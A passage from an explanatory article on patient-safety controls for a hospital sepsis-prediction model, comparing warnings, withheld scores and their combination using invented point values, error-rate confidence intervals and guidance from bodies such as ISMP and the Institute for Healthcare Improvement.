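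The calculation also assumes that clinicians treat a missing score as neutral. If they took it as a sign of low risk, some patients would come to the same harm as if the software had shown the wrong score. If that happened with about 18% of the 300 wrong predictions, withholding scores would no longer do better than the warning. The deferral experiment makes a figure of that size plausible, although it involved respiratory failure and used a message meant to prevent this misunderstanding.

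Other assumptions favour the warning. It does well on the assumption that a second look helps clinicians tell wrong scores from right ones, but nobody has measured how well they can do this for sepsis. If a second look instead led them to drop half of all the affected predictions, right or wrong, the warning would be equivalent to withholding 20% of the scores at random. Its value would then be a fifth of the value of withholding them all, or 100 points. Such a warning is never the best choice, because withholding all the scores is better if withholding helps patients, and doing neither is better if it harms them.

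The hospital also has to know the error rate fairly precisely. If reviewers checked 50 affected predictions and found 15 wrong, the estimate would be 30%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 45%. Withholding the predictions could be harmful at the lower end and easily the best choice at the upper end. With 90 errors in 300 predictions, the interval would narrow to about 25% to 35%, just above the 24% threshold. A hospital that can't review that many charts could start with a warning and reconsider when it has more cases, since a warning does much less harm than withholding if the true error rate is low.

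### When information is the only control

Software can't withhold a score if the record doesn't show that the model's weakness affects the patient. When a patient mentions chemotherapy at another hospital, only a doctor at the bedside who knows about the weakness can connect the two. The same is true when an input is unreliable for a reason nobody records, such as a temperature taken just after a cold drink.

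A hospital may also be unable to change a vendor's model. It can ask for a fix, but until one arrives, it may only be able to switch the model off for everyone or tell staff about the problem. The Joint Commission accepts weaker actions as temporary measures until stronger ones are in place. An email warning meant to be temporary easily becomes permanent, so the hospital should set a date to check whether the fix has arrived.

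Even good safeguards leave some risk that only information can address. A retrained model will still make mistakes, and EU law requires manufacturers to disclose the risks that remain.

### Combining the two

Some technical safeguards are dangerous unless they come with information for clinicians. A system that withholds a score needs to show a message so that clinicians don't mistake the blank for a low score, and a hard stop needs instructions for overriding it in an emergency. The National Patient Safety Foundation says that training and policies are often necessary but are unlikely to produce lasting improvement alone.

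ISMP likewise recommends layering controls of different strengths, such as staff education and a forcing function. But ECRI also relays ISMP's caution that too many alerts and checklists can become a burden. If the software already withholds a score, adding a warning gives the clinician nothing further to act on.

A better combination uses each control where its net value is highest. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* lists actions that work at different points on the same problem, in a case where a patient's primary care doctor never learned of an abnormal chest X-ray and the patient returned a year later with advanced lung cancer. The stronger action is to make discharge documents automatically flag such results and require the doctor to acknowledge them. The intermediate action is to tell patients why they need follow-up and give them written contact information.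 A hospital that did both would have a second chance to catch the result if the doctor acknowledged the flag but didn't act on it.

For the sepsis model, the hospital could group the affected predictions by how often they are wrong. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 predictions are for patients with very low white blood cell counts, and 120 of those are wrong (60%). Of the other 800, 180 are wrong (22.5%). Under the same invented assumptions, withholding the 200 predictions adds 400 points, and showing a warning with the other 800 adds 152.

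| Control | Net value |
|---|---|
| Warning on all 1,000 | +280 points |
| Withholding all 1,000 | +500 points |
| Withholding 200 and a warning on 800 | +552 points |

The combination also keeps 620 correct predictions on the screen that clinicians would lose if the software withheld everything. But its 52-point advantage is small, and it disappears if the blood count separates wrong predictions from correct ones less well in new patients than in the records the hospital used to choose the rule.
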